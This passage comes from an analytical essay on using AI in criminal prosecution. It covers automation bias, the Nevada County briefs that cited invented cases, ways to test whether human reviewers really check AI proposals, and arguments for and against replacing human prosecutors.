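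Such a comparison would find prosecutors who differ from their colleagues, but it would miss a bias that the whole office shares, because the model would have learned it too. It might also flag the North Carolina prosecutors who offset racial disparities as outliers, and a supervisor who pushed them back towards the average would undo their correction. An office might hesitate to run the comparison because it would produce a list of similar suspects whom the office treated differently, which is the evidence that defendants need to prove selective prosecution.

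Kutateladze's other proposal goes further. He suggests using AI to identify misdemeanour cases that should be dismissed in Cook County, Illinois, where these cases go straight to court without a prosecutor reviewing them first. This would be recommendation if the software only flagged cases for a lawyer, and replacement if it dismissed them itself, though no prosecutor there makes that decision now. The models' tendency to favour charging suggests that the software would miss many weak cases. The suspects in those cases would be no worse off than today, but victims would have good reason to object if the software dismissed a sound case that nobody had read.

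## When a human reviewer decides and when they only sign

The case for AI as an assistant depends on whether the prosecutor who reads its work will catch its mistakes, so that the office gets both the software's speed and a lawyer's judgment. If she signs without checking, the software has replaced her in practice, even if the office still calls it an assistant.

### What real review takes

A prosecutor decides a case only if she is free to reach a different answer and would notice a reason to do so. She needs authority, time, competence, access to the underlying evidence and a view of her own.

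Any office can write a rule that prosecutors may reject the AI's proposals, but the rule gives them little authority if a manager gets a monthly list of everyone who rejected one and asks each of them to explain. A new prosecutor will soon learn that approving proposals means fewer meetings. Whether reviewers have enough time is easier to check. Someone who approves sixty charges in an hour has a minute for each, which is too short to read most police reports.

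Evidence is harder to review, because AI may have changed it before the prosecutor sees it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, and reports that many are already being tested. The tasks include writing a witness statement from an interview transcript and listing the passages where witnesses support each other's accounts. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds something to a statement that makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. An addition can also ruin a good case if the defence finds it and the witness then looks unreliable.

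Suppose a witness told the officer that a man "had something in his hand", and the drafted statement has him holding a knife. The witness may sign it without noticing. However carefully a prosecutor reads the statement, she will think the evidence supports a weapons charge, because only the recording shows the mistake. An office could have this problem even if it had banned AI from charging decisions.

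Competence means knowing both the law and how the software fails. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes an appeal brief that a New Mexico defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, prepared with ChatGPT. The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them officers. Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before signing, and the court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board. A lawyer who knew only that chatbots invent case names might have looked up every case and still missed the invented witnesses, because finding them required comparing the brief with the trial record.

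### Automation bias and anchoring

Offices are most likely to overlook the condition that reviewers form their own view first. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the Albuquerque prosecutor had started from a memorandum recommending an attempted murder charge, she might have stopped looking for faults once the recommendation seemed reasonable.

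Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the research, most of which comes from outside the law. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to attention, because people check a system less when they have other things to do and it seems to be working. A 2012 review, mainly of software that advises doctors, found that people who rely too heavily on such advice may adopt its mistakes. Language models may make the problem worse because they give fluent reasons for their answers, which makes the answers more believable. But a careful reviewer can check those reasons, so their effect probably depends on how much time she has.

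Some of this deference is sensible. If the AI has been right in the last fifty files, a busy prosecutor has good reason to spend less time on the next one, so improving the AI can weaken the human check. If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, there is an error for her to find in about one of every 12 files. If a better version is wrong in 1%, she may work for days without finding an error, and the mistakes that remain will probably be harder to see.

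*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. But there is little direct evidence about how it affects prosecutors. Pulvino and colleagues tested a model's memos but not how prosecutors would respond to them. Nobody appears to have given prosecutors a set of AI charging proposals, some of them wrong, and published how many they accepted.

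### Judges who followed risk scores and departed from them

The closest field evidence concerns judges. For some felony defendants, Virginia gave judges a score estimating the risk of a new offence and a sentencing recommendation based on that score. The judges could ignore both. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compared sentences with and without the tool and found that judges sometimes followed it and sometimes departed from it.

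The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, so the tool plainly influenced them. But they followed its recommendations slightly less than half the time. When they departed from them, they tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so the judges had a defensible aim that the scores did not reflect. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, although one might expect judges to rely on them more.

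Reviewers who make their own decisions can also do harm when they depart from a tool's recommendations. In Kentucky, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was part of a bail reform, but it increased racial disparities in pretrial release without increasing the number of people released. An office that wants real review should leave reviewers free to disagree with the tool and expect them to have good reasons when they do.

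*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Its main support is the first randomized field trial of a judicial risk tool, which covered 1,891 cases and found no effect on decisions. This usefully corrects the assumption that officials will always do what a computer recommends. But if about half the cases had the tool and the measured outcomes occurred about 30% of the time, the trial would usually have detected a change of six percentage points but could easily have missed one of two or three. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out. In Virginia, the average sentence hardly changed, although individual defendants got more or less time because of their scores.

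These findings may not fully apply to a prosecutor who uses a language model. A risk score is one number, and a judge sees it alongside arguments from both sides. A charging memorandum sets out what happened, what the law requires and what the prosecutor should do, and no defence lawyer is there to object. She may have read nothing else about the case. These differences make her more likely to defer to the model than the judges in the studies were to defer to the score, though nobody has measured by how much.

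### Six briefs in Nevada County

The best-documented example of prosecutors signing unchecked material comes from Nevada County, a small county in northern California. Between August and November 2025, its district attorney's office filed six briefs containing false legal material in four criminal cases. This table is based on *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), a court filing by lawyers for one of the defendants. The last column counts the days from filing until the office asked to withdraw the brief or corrected all the errors.

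| Defendant and subject of the brief | Filed in 2025 | Who found the errors | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, excluding evidence | 8 August | Judge | 20 |
| McGrath, mental health diversion | 13 August | Defence | 145 |
| Kjoller, release from jail before trial | 4 September | Defence | 176 |
| Mosley, mental health diversion | 11 September | Defence | 126 |
| McGrath, amended brief | 13 November | Defence | 53 |
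| Mosley, amended brief | 13 November | Defence | 63 |

In each brief, a prosecutor asked a judge to refuse something a defendant wanted. Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial, and the prosecution's brief argued for keeping him there. It cited three cases that do not exist. The reference numbers belonged to real cases about other matters, including whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. The prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, had verified the brief under penalty of perjury.

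On 28 August, a week before Maxwell filed the Kjoller brief, a judge told Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about the false quotations in the Turner brief. Another prosecutor had written that brief. Stuart says the office immediately warned its lawyers not to rely on AI and told them to check their earlier filings.

The amended briefs are in some ways more worrying than the originals. Defence lawyers had pointed out specific errors, so whoever revised the briefs knew they needed checking. According to Santina and colleagues, the new versions dropped some invented quotations but still cited the same cases for points those cases did not address. One replaced a false citation with a real case that did not support the argument either. A lawyer has to read a case to know whether it supports an argument, not just confirm that it exists.

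The office's explanation changed. In an early statement published by YubaNet, it acknowledged AI errors in one filing, which it said it had withdrawn at once, and blamed the other errors on people. Maxwell told the court of appeal that her wrong citations belonged to real cases, and told one of Kjoller's lawyers that she had mixed up cases open in different browser tabs. The court of appeal denied requests for sanctions. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026) reports that the California Supreme Court sent the matter back in January 2026. It directed the court of appeal to make the office explain why it should not face sanctions, and said the court of appeal could appoint a referee to hear evidence.

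The office conceded much more in its February response. District Attorney Jesse Wilson acknowledged that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of AI errors and that the office "was not fully prepared" for the technology's risks, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. The office had trained its lawyers, begun using an AI tool from an established legal research service, and taken one prosecutor off her cases. An audit of 18 months of briefs had found only minor errors, which did not appear to come from AI. Santina and colleagues object that the office did not explain who carried out the audit or how they ruled out AI, and had not told the defence which cases contained the errors.

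In August 2026, Maxwell gave her own account in a sworn declaration, reported by the news site CalMatters in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026). She said Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training on it, and that junior lawyers often worked with minimal supervision. She also said her supervisor refused to let her report the mistakes at once and apologise. Maxwell had joined the office in July 2024, her first job after law school, and said she had used a language model to edit her briefs without knowing that it might insert cases that do not exist. Senior colleagues had left and her workload had grown. She described brain fog from diabetes and said she could not tell which errors came from AI, her illness or her own drafting.

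These allegations come from someone who was arguing against being sanctioned, and no court has ruled on them. The office did not immediately respond when CalMatters asked about them. Part of the account is consistent with the date of the office's internal AI policy, issued on 10 November 2025, after the four original briefs, and with its admission that it was not fully prepared. But a court would need to hear from both women to assess the claim that a supervisor delayed the apology.

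CalMatters reported days after the declaration that the court of appeal had appointed a judge to investigate. *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, by Civil Rights Corps, the nonprofit that represents Kjoller, says only that the court announced it intended to appoint a referee. No findings appear to have come out since. It is also unclear whether the false citations changed any result. Kjoller obtained a new bail hearing despite the brief, and he was later convicted at trial of illegally possessing firearms.

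If Maxwell's account is right, she had the authority to change every word but lacked time, supervision and a basic understanding of the tool. A general reminder to verify citations gave her none of these. In all six briefs, a judge or the defence found the problems before the office did. Briefs go to an opponent who has every reason to look for mistakes, but internal charging memoranda stay within the office. If a memorandum leads to a decision not to prosecute, nobody outside the office may ever read it.

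Few similar cases involving prosecutors are known. In late 2025, the ABA Journal reported that a database of AI errors in court filings listed only one such case, from Israel. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* reports that a federal government lawyer in North Carolina has since resigned over an AI-assisted brief in a civil case about health insurance. The low count may mean that prosecutors are careful, but California's public defenders told the court that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to be discovered, and finding them takes work. Kjoller's public defender asked for $23,000 in fees for the time he spent uncovering the errors.

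### What an override rate can show

An office that wants to know whether its reviewers are deciding or only signing will probably look at how often they change the AI's proposals. This override rate is useful mainly when the office also knows how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI recommends whether to charge in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 80 of them, or 8%. Reviewers change 10 recommendations, or 1%. Even if every change corrects an error, 70 decisions, or 7%, are still wrong. The error rate is higher if any of the changes are mistakes. This table compares four invented groups of reviewers.

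| Reviewers | Recommendations changed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely intervene, always right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Rarely intervene, sometimes wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 | 78 |
| Change 10% at random | 100 | 8 | 92 | 164 |
| Read every file closely | 75 | 65 | 10 | 25 |

The random reviewers have the highest override rate and do twice as much harm as they would by approving everything. A manager who set a target for overrides could easily produce this result. A low override rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are only signing. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who changed 1% of its decisions might have caught every error.

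Offices commonly defend nominal review by saying that human oversight deals with the AI's mistakes. That cannot be true of an office where the AI makes mistakes in 8% of cases and prosecutors almost never change its proposals, so an office that makes all three claims must be wrong about at least one.

Defenders of replacement can use the same numbers. If prosecutors working alone would get 120 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the office would make fewer errors, 78, even with the worst of the inattentive reviewers. But all the improvement would come from the AI, and approving everything would have produced almost the same result without the cost of review. Anyone who thinks the human matters has to show that she corrects the AI's errors, or defend her presence on some other ground.

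All of this assumes somebody knows which decisions were wrong. Discretionary cases may have no agreed answer, and an override may only mean that the prosecutor gives more weight to remorse, just as the Virginia judges gave more weight to youth.

### Making the reviewer decide

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the prosecutor record her own view before she sees the AI's. She reads the file, enters a charge or a declination with a short reason, and then opens the AI's proposal. She may change her mind, but the system keeps both answers. California's blind charging reviews already follow a similar sequence.

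Prosecutors' offices can also measure the AI's influence by comparing cases that prosecutors decide before seeing its proposal with similar cases they decide after seeing it. Suppose they agree with the AI in 80% of the first group and 97% of the second. The proposal is then changing their decision in about 17% of cases, either because its arguments are good or because they defer to it. Reading a sample of those files would show which.

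Requiring a prosecutor to write down her own view before she sees the AI's proposal adds a lot of work, because she has to do the reading that the AI was supposed to save her. The AI then provides a second opinion, which may reduce errors but won't save much time. People can also become attached to an answer once they have written it down, and then reject a correct proposal. An office could limit the extra work by requiring a first view only in all serious or borderline cases and in a random tenth of the rest.

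Planted test cases take less time. A supervisor puts a file with a deliberately wrong proposal into the ordinary queue and sees whether the reviewer rejects it. The flawed police reports that Pulvino and colleagues wrote would be suitable. Reviewing twenty such files a year, at 12 minutes each, would take each prosecutor four hours.

Twenty planted cases are too few to judge one prosecutor fairly. If she catches 12 of the 20, her true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. Ten prosecutors who together catch 120 of 200 give a much better estimate for the office, between about 53% and 67%. Planted cases reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and the system has to remove them before a charge against an invented suspect reaches a court. Staff may also resent them as traps, so an office should announce the practice even if it doesn't identify the test files.

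Many review systems would naturally ask for a reason only when the prosecutor disagrees with the AI. That makes agreeing quicker, and a tired prosecutor will agree. Asking for a reason either way removes this incentive. To approve a charge, she might have to name the weakest element of the offence and the evidence that proves it. In Albuquerque, that would have forced the prosecutor to think about intent to kill.

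If each note takes two minutes, writing one for every charging decision the Crown Prosecution Service made in 2025-26 would take about 7,900 hours, the work of about five full-time lawyers. That is little for an organisation of its size. The greater risk is that the notes become worthless because prosecutors paste in the same sentence every time or have a chatbot write them. A supervisor who reads a few each week would notice the repeated sentence but probably not the chatbot's writing.

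The most informative check is to have a second prosecutor decide a random sample of cases afresh, using the complete file but without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include declinations as well as charges. At 35 minutes a file, a sample of 300 would take 175 hours. If the second prosecutor disagrees in 21 of them, or 7%, the disagreement rate across all cases is probably between 4% and 11%. Some of that will be ordinary disagreement between lawyers, so the office also needs to know how often two prosecutors differ when neither has seen the AI's proposal.

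Technical fixes can help with narrower problems. A legal research tool, for example, will catch many invented cases. But Mary-Beth Moylan, who teaches professional responsibility at McGeorge School of Law, told The Sacramento Bee that AI products from research companies can still generate inaccurate information and are likely to miss when a judge is playing down part of a ruling.

An office might reasonably decide that careful human review isn't worth the money for minor traffic offences. It should then admit that the software is making those decisions, and test the software accordingly. If the office instead pays a lawyer to approve sixty files an hour, it misleads suspects into thinking that somebody considered their case.

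### How junior prosecutors learn judgment

All these safeguards depend on prosecutors who have learned to recognise a bad charging decision. The essay in The New Atlantis argues that AI threatens the supply of such prosecutors. A junior prosecutor learns the law's structure by doing the work and having a senior colleague correct it. If a chatbot writes the memorandum and she tidies it up, she may produce a good document without learning why it is good. Any skill she uses to improve the draft benefits only that chat session.

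If that is right, AI assistance could gradually weaken the human review it relies on. An office that adopts AI today has reviewers who learned to charge cases without it. In fifteen years, its senior lawyers may be people who have mostly approved the AI's proposals, and their review could become nominal even though they have the time and authority to disagree.

One sensible reply is that routine drafting teaches very little. A prosecutor who has written forty shoplifting complaints will not learn much from the next one, and copying names and dates into a form teaches her nothing about whether to charge. If AI took over that work, she could spend the time watching trials or arguing about difficult files with a supervisor. AI might even teach her directly. A junior who forgot the fireworks defence in the Albuquerque case would benefit from software that suggested it after she had written her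 own analysis.

Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Filling in a form and working out whether the evidence shows intent to kill may both count as "drafting" on a timesheet, but only the second develops judgment. The reply also depends on the office using the saved hours for training, but the office could instead give the junior more cases or hire fewer juniors.

On Maxwell's account, senior lawyers in Nevada County had left and junior ones often worked with almost no oversight. If she was hardly getting any supervised correction, AI may have hidden the lack of it rather than caused it, because a new lawyer with a chatbot can produce a finished-looking brief without asking anyone for help. Law schools do not yet make up for the missing supervision. Moylan said that courses on AI are so new that lawyers who graduated more than 18 months ago may never have discussed how to use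 it.

Nobody appears to have followed a group of new prosecutors to see whether those who use AI learn more slowly, so the size of the danger is unknown. An office could find out fairly cheaply by having new lawyers decide one file in four without AI throughout their first two years and discuss those decisions with a supervisor. It could then compare each year's recruits on these files with earlier recruits at the same stage. If the later recruits did worse, the office would have a warning while it still employed people who could teach them.

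## Whether a human should prosecute even if the machine is as good

If AI made no more mistakes than a good prosecutor, an office could no longer justify human review by the errors it catches. Today's models are not that good, at least at discretionary decisions, but imagining one that is lets us ask whether a person should decide whom the state accuses even when a machine would decide equally well.

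### Henderson's argument from role-reversibility

Henderson imagines a machine at least as capable as a human in every area of thought, including moral reasoning. He has little patience with people who prefer human lawyers simply because they are human, and he thinks many prosecutors are not competent enough for the power they hold. He still finds a reason to keep them, which can be set out in four steps:

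1. In a democracy, people who pass criminal judgment on others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. This is role-reversibility.
2. Prosecutors pass judgment. The public expects them to drop many cases they could win, and almost nobody can review a decision to drop one.
3. A machine cannot stand trial, so it cannot change places with a suspect.
4. There is therefore a reason to keep human prosecutors, however well the machine performs.

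The principle of role-reversibility comes from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which applies it mainly to juries. A juror who drives, for example, can convict someone of dangerous driving knowing that she could one day be the defendant. They think this awareness makes judgment a form of self-government, and they would accept robot jurors only once robots were also defendants.

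Defence lawyers are different because they don't judge anyone. Henderson quotes Henry Brougham, who represented Queen Caroline in 1820 and said an advocate must protect the client whatever harm this does to others. A defence lawyer serves only the client and doesn't exercise power on the public's behalf, so Henderson sees no democratic reason to require a human. He would welcome capable robot defence lawyers, since many poor defendants have overworked lawyers and some have none at their bail hearings.

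It is not clear how much role-reversibility protects suspects in practice. A prosecutor is subject to the law against theft, but on a lawyer's salary she is unlikely to ever steal baby formula. If the principle works through sympathy, it probably helps careless drivers more than poor shoplifters. If it requires only that the same law apply to her, it may not change how she decides.

*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters for the results it helps achieve, and that AI judges might achieve them without it. The same could be true of AI prosecutors. For example, if the aim is to prevent needless harshness, a prosecutor's office could set its system to be lenient and check the results.

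This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks role-reversibility matters regardless of its results. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) takes that view and says it supports keeping some human judgment even if machines become better in every measurable way. But in his 2019 article, Henderson thinks large enough gains in accuracy and fairness might justify robot prosecutors.

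### What guilty pleas do to the human safeguard

Henderson thinks the gains might be worth it mainly because a human judge or jury would still decide whether the defendant is guilty. A robot prosecutor would therefore have to persuade people who could themselves be defendants.

This seldom happens in the American federal courts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 cases from the 2025 fiscal year. Defendants pleaded guilty in 97.7% of them, which leaves about 1,500 trials. Even in murder cases, three out of four defendants pleaded guilty.

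A judge has to accept each plea, so a human still takes part, but the judge mainly checks that the defendant understands the plea and is making it voluntarily, and that it has some factual basis. Nobody at the hearing listens to witnesses or considers whether a wiser prosecutor would have dropped the case.

Juries influence these cases indirectly, because many defendants plead guilty when they expect a jury to convict them, but the difference in sentences can distort that choice. An American Bar Association task force found that defendants who plead guilty receive seven years less on average than they would risk at trial, according to ABA Journal's *Plea bargaining reform urged by ABA task force in new report*. An innocent man might face ten years if a jury convicts him and three if he pleads guilty. If he has a 40% chance of conviction, his expected sentence at trial is four years, so the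 plea looks better even though a jury would probably acquit him. The task force, which included prosecutors and judges, found "substantial evidence" that innocent people do plead guilty under such pressure, according to GBH's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023).

The charge largely determines how much pressure a defendant faces to plead guilty. If software chose the charge, it would set the terms on which most defendants give up their right to a jury. Henderson's safeguard is therefore weak in the United States and somewhat stronger in England, where more cases go to trial.

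Henderson himself also replies that people need protection from prosecution as well as from wrongful conviction, because even an arrest can ruin someone's life, let alone a prosecution that ends in acquittal.

He suggests combining human and machine. In one version, nobody could be prosecuted unless both agreed. Suspects would gain a second chance of having a bad case dropped, but a victim could see the machine block a charge the human prosecutor wanted to bring. In another version, the human would decide alone but might have to publish written reasons for rejecting the machine's advice to charge or to drop a case.

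### Who answers for a charge

Andrews and McCants argue that because the prosecutor in the Albuquerque shooting put her name to the charge, she was responsible for answering defence motions, explaining the charge on appeal and proving it to a jury. If she was wrong, other people could examine her reasoning and correct it. They say a language model's answer has no named authority behind it and no record of the rules that produced it. They do not think better accuracy would solve this, since institutions can survive mistakes only if they can explain and correct them. They also point out that chatbot companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of use.

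A signature does matter when something goes wrong. Maxwell's signature did not keep invented cases out of the Kjoller brief in Nevada County, but it gave the court someone to question. A more accurate program would have made the error less likely but would not have given the court anyone to question.

But prosecutors rarely have to give the explanation that Andrews and McCants value. The Albuquerque court papers left out the prosecutor's reasoning, and if the man had pleaded guilty at once, she might never have had to explain it to anyone outside her office. Prosecutors explain even less when they drop a case. Henderson writes that "we currently know next to nothing about prosecutorial declinations", and that people expect prosecutors to explain only the few that attract public or political attention.

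A well-designed system could give a fuller account of why it dropped a case than a human prosecutor, who may not remember a shoplifting case she dropped last spring. For every dropped case, the system could record which documents it read, which version of the charging policy it applied, which part of the offence it found too little evidence for, and what further evidence would change the result. The office could send the victim a summary and publish totals for all dropped cases.

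The system's written reasons might not be what produced its decision. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a law review essay on AI judges, Volokh (2019) accepts this but says people have the same problem. They often can't tell why they believed one witness and not another, so they come up with an explanation afterwards. Rerunning a case with one fact changed, as in a bias audit, gives some evidence of what affected the decision.

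An office could also make the official who approved the system answerable for its decisions. Chief prosecutors already answer for thousands of decisions they have never read. But when one goes badly wrong, a chief prosecutor can ask the lawyer who made it to explain, and can retrain or dismiss her. If AI replaced those lawyers, nobody would have considered the case, so the chief prosecutor would have no one to ask for an explanation.

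How much it matters that a person can be held accountable depends on what accountability is for. If it is meant to keep a mistake from recurring, correcting the software may work better than reprimanding a lawyer, because the correction applies to every later case. But a man who spent four months in jail on a bad charge may think he is owed an answer from a person who chose to charge him and could have chosen differently, which a software log cannot give him.

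### Whether a machine can show mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. He reasons that justice gives people what they deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules cannot fully explain it.

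Much of the leniency that prosecutors show comes from applying legal tests rather than from mercy in this sense, and a machine could learn to apply those tests too. The Chinese rules that Lu and colleagues gave their models list the usual reasons for sparing a guilty suspect, such as surrender, confession, repayment, forgiveness by the victim and a clean record. English prosecutors also work through published questions when deciding whether to prosecute.

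A prosecutor may let someone go even when every published factor favours prosecution. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, describes how sharply legal theorists disagree about whether she should. Jeffrie Murphy calls mercy a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel argues that it is unfair to both victim and offender. Its defenders include Antony Duff, Carol Steiker and Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum compares showing mercy to reading a novel, because both involve judging an act within the story of a whole life, including past hardship (Gray 2024).

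A practical argument about prosecutors supports Murphy and Markel's side. If a prosecutor can explain why a suspect's life story justified dropping the case, her office can add that reason to its guidance and apply it to everybody. Without an explanation, nobody can tell whether she was showing mercy or doing a favour for a friend's son. An office that has to treat people equally will therefore want the reason in writing, and a machine can then use it too.

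Volokh distinguishes merciful judgments from merciful judges. He would have experts compare decisions by people and machines without knowing who made them, and choose the most compassionate. If they chose a machine's decision, he thinks it would not matter whether the machine felt anything, because a suspect who goes home to her children is equally free either way.

Mercy seems to require someone who understands what punishment would mean and chooses to spare the person. A program that dropped one provable case in a hundred at random would give people undeserved leniency that no rule could explain, but hardly anyone would call that mercy. For those who think prosecutors should show mercy at all, this supports keeping a human prosecutor, though in a fairly narrow role, because most lenient decisions have reasons that an office can write down.

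### Control of charging policy

Most American district attorneys are elected, partly on their promises about whom to prosecute. If an office bought its decisions from a software company, those choices would depend in part on how the company had trained its model. Juries also give communities some influence over prosecutors, but JURIST's *American Bar Association* (2023) reports that the bar association's task force found the community's voice "almost entirely lost" when most cases end in guilty pleas, so elections would be one of the few controls left.

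Voters could lose control over who gets charged through a software update, without anyone intending it. Suppose a prosecutor's office uses a system that files charges in 40% of 10,000 borderline theft cases a year. The company that makes the system releases a new version that does better on general tests but files charges in 50% of those cases. A thousand more people a year now face prosecution, although no official decided that they should.

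Officials could avoid much of this by approving their own charging policy first, as Andrews and McCants propose, and publishing it. A district attorney could announce that the office will not charge a first theft under $200 unless the suspect used or threatened violence. Her opponent could campaign for a $50 limit. Voters would know more about the policy than they do now, when much of it exists only as office habit. Software would also apply the limit in every case, while some assistant prosecutors might ignore it.

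But no written policy covers everything. A policy might require the system to consider a suspect's remorse and the harm to a shopkeeper without specifying how much weight to give each one. The model's training would then determine the weights. The office could test how the model handles such gaps by running every new version on the same several hundred files. It could refuse any update that changed the results unless the district attorney approved it. To do that, it would need a contract that let it keep the old version in the meantime.

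The more control officials have over an AI prosecutor, the more damage a bad official can do with it. A district attorney who wants to charge political opponents on thin evidence now needs lawyers to draft and sign the papers, and some of them will refuse, resign or call a reporter. If AI replaced those lawyers, the district attorney might only need to change its instructions. Courts could still dismiss the charges, but only after the opponents had been publicly accused.

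Corruption raises a similar problem. Anggraeny, Fernando and Rinaldi (2025), in *Robot Prosecutors and the Future of Criminal Justice in Indonesia*, report that at least 22 Indonesian prosecutors became suspects in corruption cases between 2015 and 2020, and that the service disciplined 101 prosecutors for various offences in the first half of 2021. They hope that AI would make bribery harder by assessing cases consistently. It probably would stop someone from paying an individual prosecutor to lose a file, but a person who bribed whoever configures the system could get a whole class of cases dropped. Volokh thinks the most serious practical concerns about AI judges are hacking and people learning to exploit a program's glitches, and both would also apply to AI prosecutors.

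### The case for replacement at its strongest

Supporters of replacement can compare the machine with the people who make these decisions now. Volokh proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker in American folklore who hammered faster than a steam drill. About ten average practitioners and a computer would each complete the same ten tasks. A panel of about ten experts would grade the results without knowing which were the computer's. The computer would pass if it did at least as well as the average human.

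A prosecutor's office cannot staff every desk with its finest trial lawyer, so the machine would not have to beat the best. In a misdemeanour court, the right comparison might be a second-year lawyer with too many files. If she misses a weak identification in one case out of ten and the machine misses it in one out of twenty, insisting on a human prosecutor means that more people will face charges based on weak identifications.

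Volokh would introduce AI gradually. It would start by writing drafts, and if judges regularly found them persuasive enough to adopt, it could be allowed to make the decisions, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. He would still require the AI to give written reasons, which most prosecutors don't give when they drop a case.

The comparison favours replacement most where no prosecutor reviews cases, as with misdemeanours in Cook County. Kutateladze, in the Gordon Institute article, says that skipping review there only appears to save effort, because the cases take more time later, and that screening by AI would be better than none. Henderson's objection has little force here, because software that could dismiss cases but not bring them would spare some people a prosecution without taking a decision away from any prosecutor.

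Replacement also looks reasonable for minor offences with clear elements. A speeding case needs a reading from a tested camera, a speed limit and proof of who was driving. The penalty is usually a fine, and a driver who disagrees can contest it before a human. If software handled 50,000 such cases a year, drivers would get quick and consistent decisions, and prosecutors could spend more time on rape and murder cases. Having a lawyer spend 20 seconds approving each speeding case would take about 280 hours a year and benefit drivers very little.

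One objection is that a machine can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even if an AI accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Even if only the output matters, as Volokh would reply, the method can affect later output. If police officers write shorter reports when they doubt a case, a program might learn to drop cases with short reports. It would do well in Volokh's test and then start dropping sound cases when the police department introduced a shorter form.

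Volokh's test also works better for legal questions than for factual ones. He would judge legal reasoning by how persuasive it is, but says that fact-finding needs a different test. A charging memorandum can be persuasive because it leaves something out, and graders who see only the same file may not notice what is missing.

### A shoplifting file that looks routine

A middle position would let AI handle routine cases and leave the difficult ones to people. Anggraeny and colleagues propose a version of this for Indonesia, with AI used in "routine, data-intensive cases" such as traffic violations, copyright infringement and financial crime, and its role limited in murder and human rights cases. Despite the article's title, they say that human prosecutors should keep the final decision even in routine cases, so the AI would be closer to recommending decisions than to replacing prosecutors.

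Their examples show that routine cases are hard to define, because the amount of judgment a case will need can't be predicted from the name of the offence. Financial crime involves a lot of data, but a fraud charge often depends on whether the suspect meant to deceive anyone. A murder case with a clear recording and a detailed confession may raise fewer questions.

Shoplifting seems a better candidate. Suppose a 24-year-old woman puts $180 worth of razor blades and perfume in her bag and walks out of a pharmacy without paying. The camera records everything, she admits it to the officer, and she has two earlier thefts on her record. The evidence proves every element of the offence, and the value of the goods and her record both favour charging her. Most prosecutors would spend only a few minutes on the file.

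But her boyfriend was waiting outside, and he had told her he would break her arm if she came back with nothing. This may be duress, a defence that broadly covers people who commit a crime because of a threat of death or serious injury and have no safe way out. If he had threatened only to throw her out of their flat, she would probably have no legal defence, but a prosecutor might still decide charging her would serve no purpose.

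Whether anyone notices the threat depends on where it appears. The officer might have written in the notes that she kept looking at a man by the door and asked whether he would find out what she had said. A good model that reads every page might well catch this, perhaps more often than a tired prosecutor would. If the threat is visible only on a camera outside the shop, somebody has to wonder about the man and ask for the recording. The threat might also be missing from the file because she was too frightened to mention him, and then a human prosecutor who worked only from the papers would miss it too.

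The example does not settle the matter in favour of humans, as some invented figures show. Of 10,000 shoplifting files, 100 contain some sign of duress. Hurried lawyers notice 50 of these and the software detects 80. Replacing the lawyers would reduce by 30 the number of people charged without the threat being considered.

The example does show that an office cannot separate routine cases from difficult ones by offence. Somebody has to read each file to tell whether it is routine. If lawyers read the files, the office saves little time. If the software reads them, it decides whether any human will ever think about the woman's situation. That may be the most important decision in her case, yet the office might still sincerely say that AI handles only the easy files.

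A right to ask for a human prosecutor would help some suspects. This woman might not use it, because the letter explaining it would arrive at the flat she shares with her boyfriend. She might also plead guilty at her first hearing while he watched from the public seats, and then no jury would hear about him.

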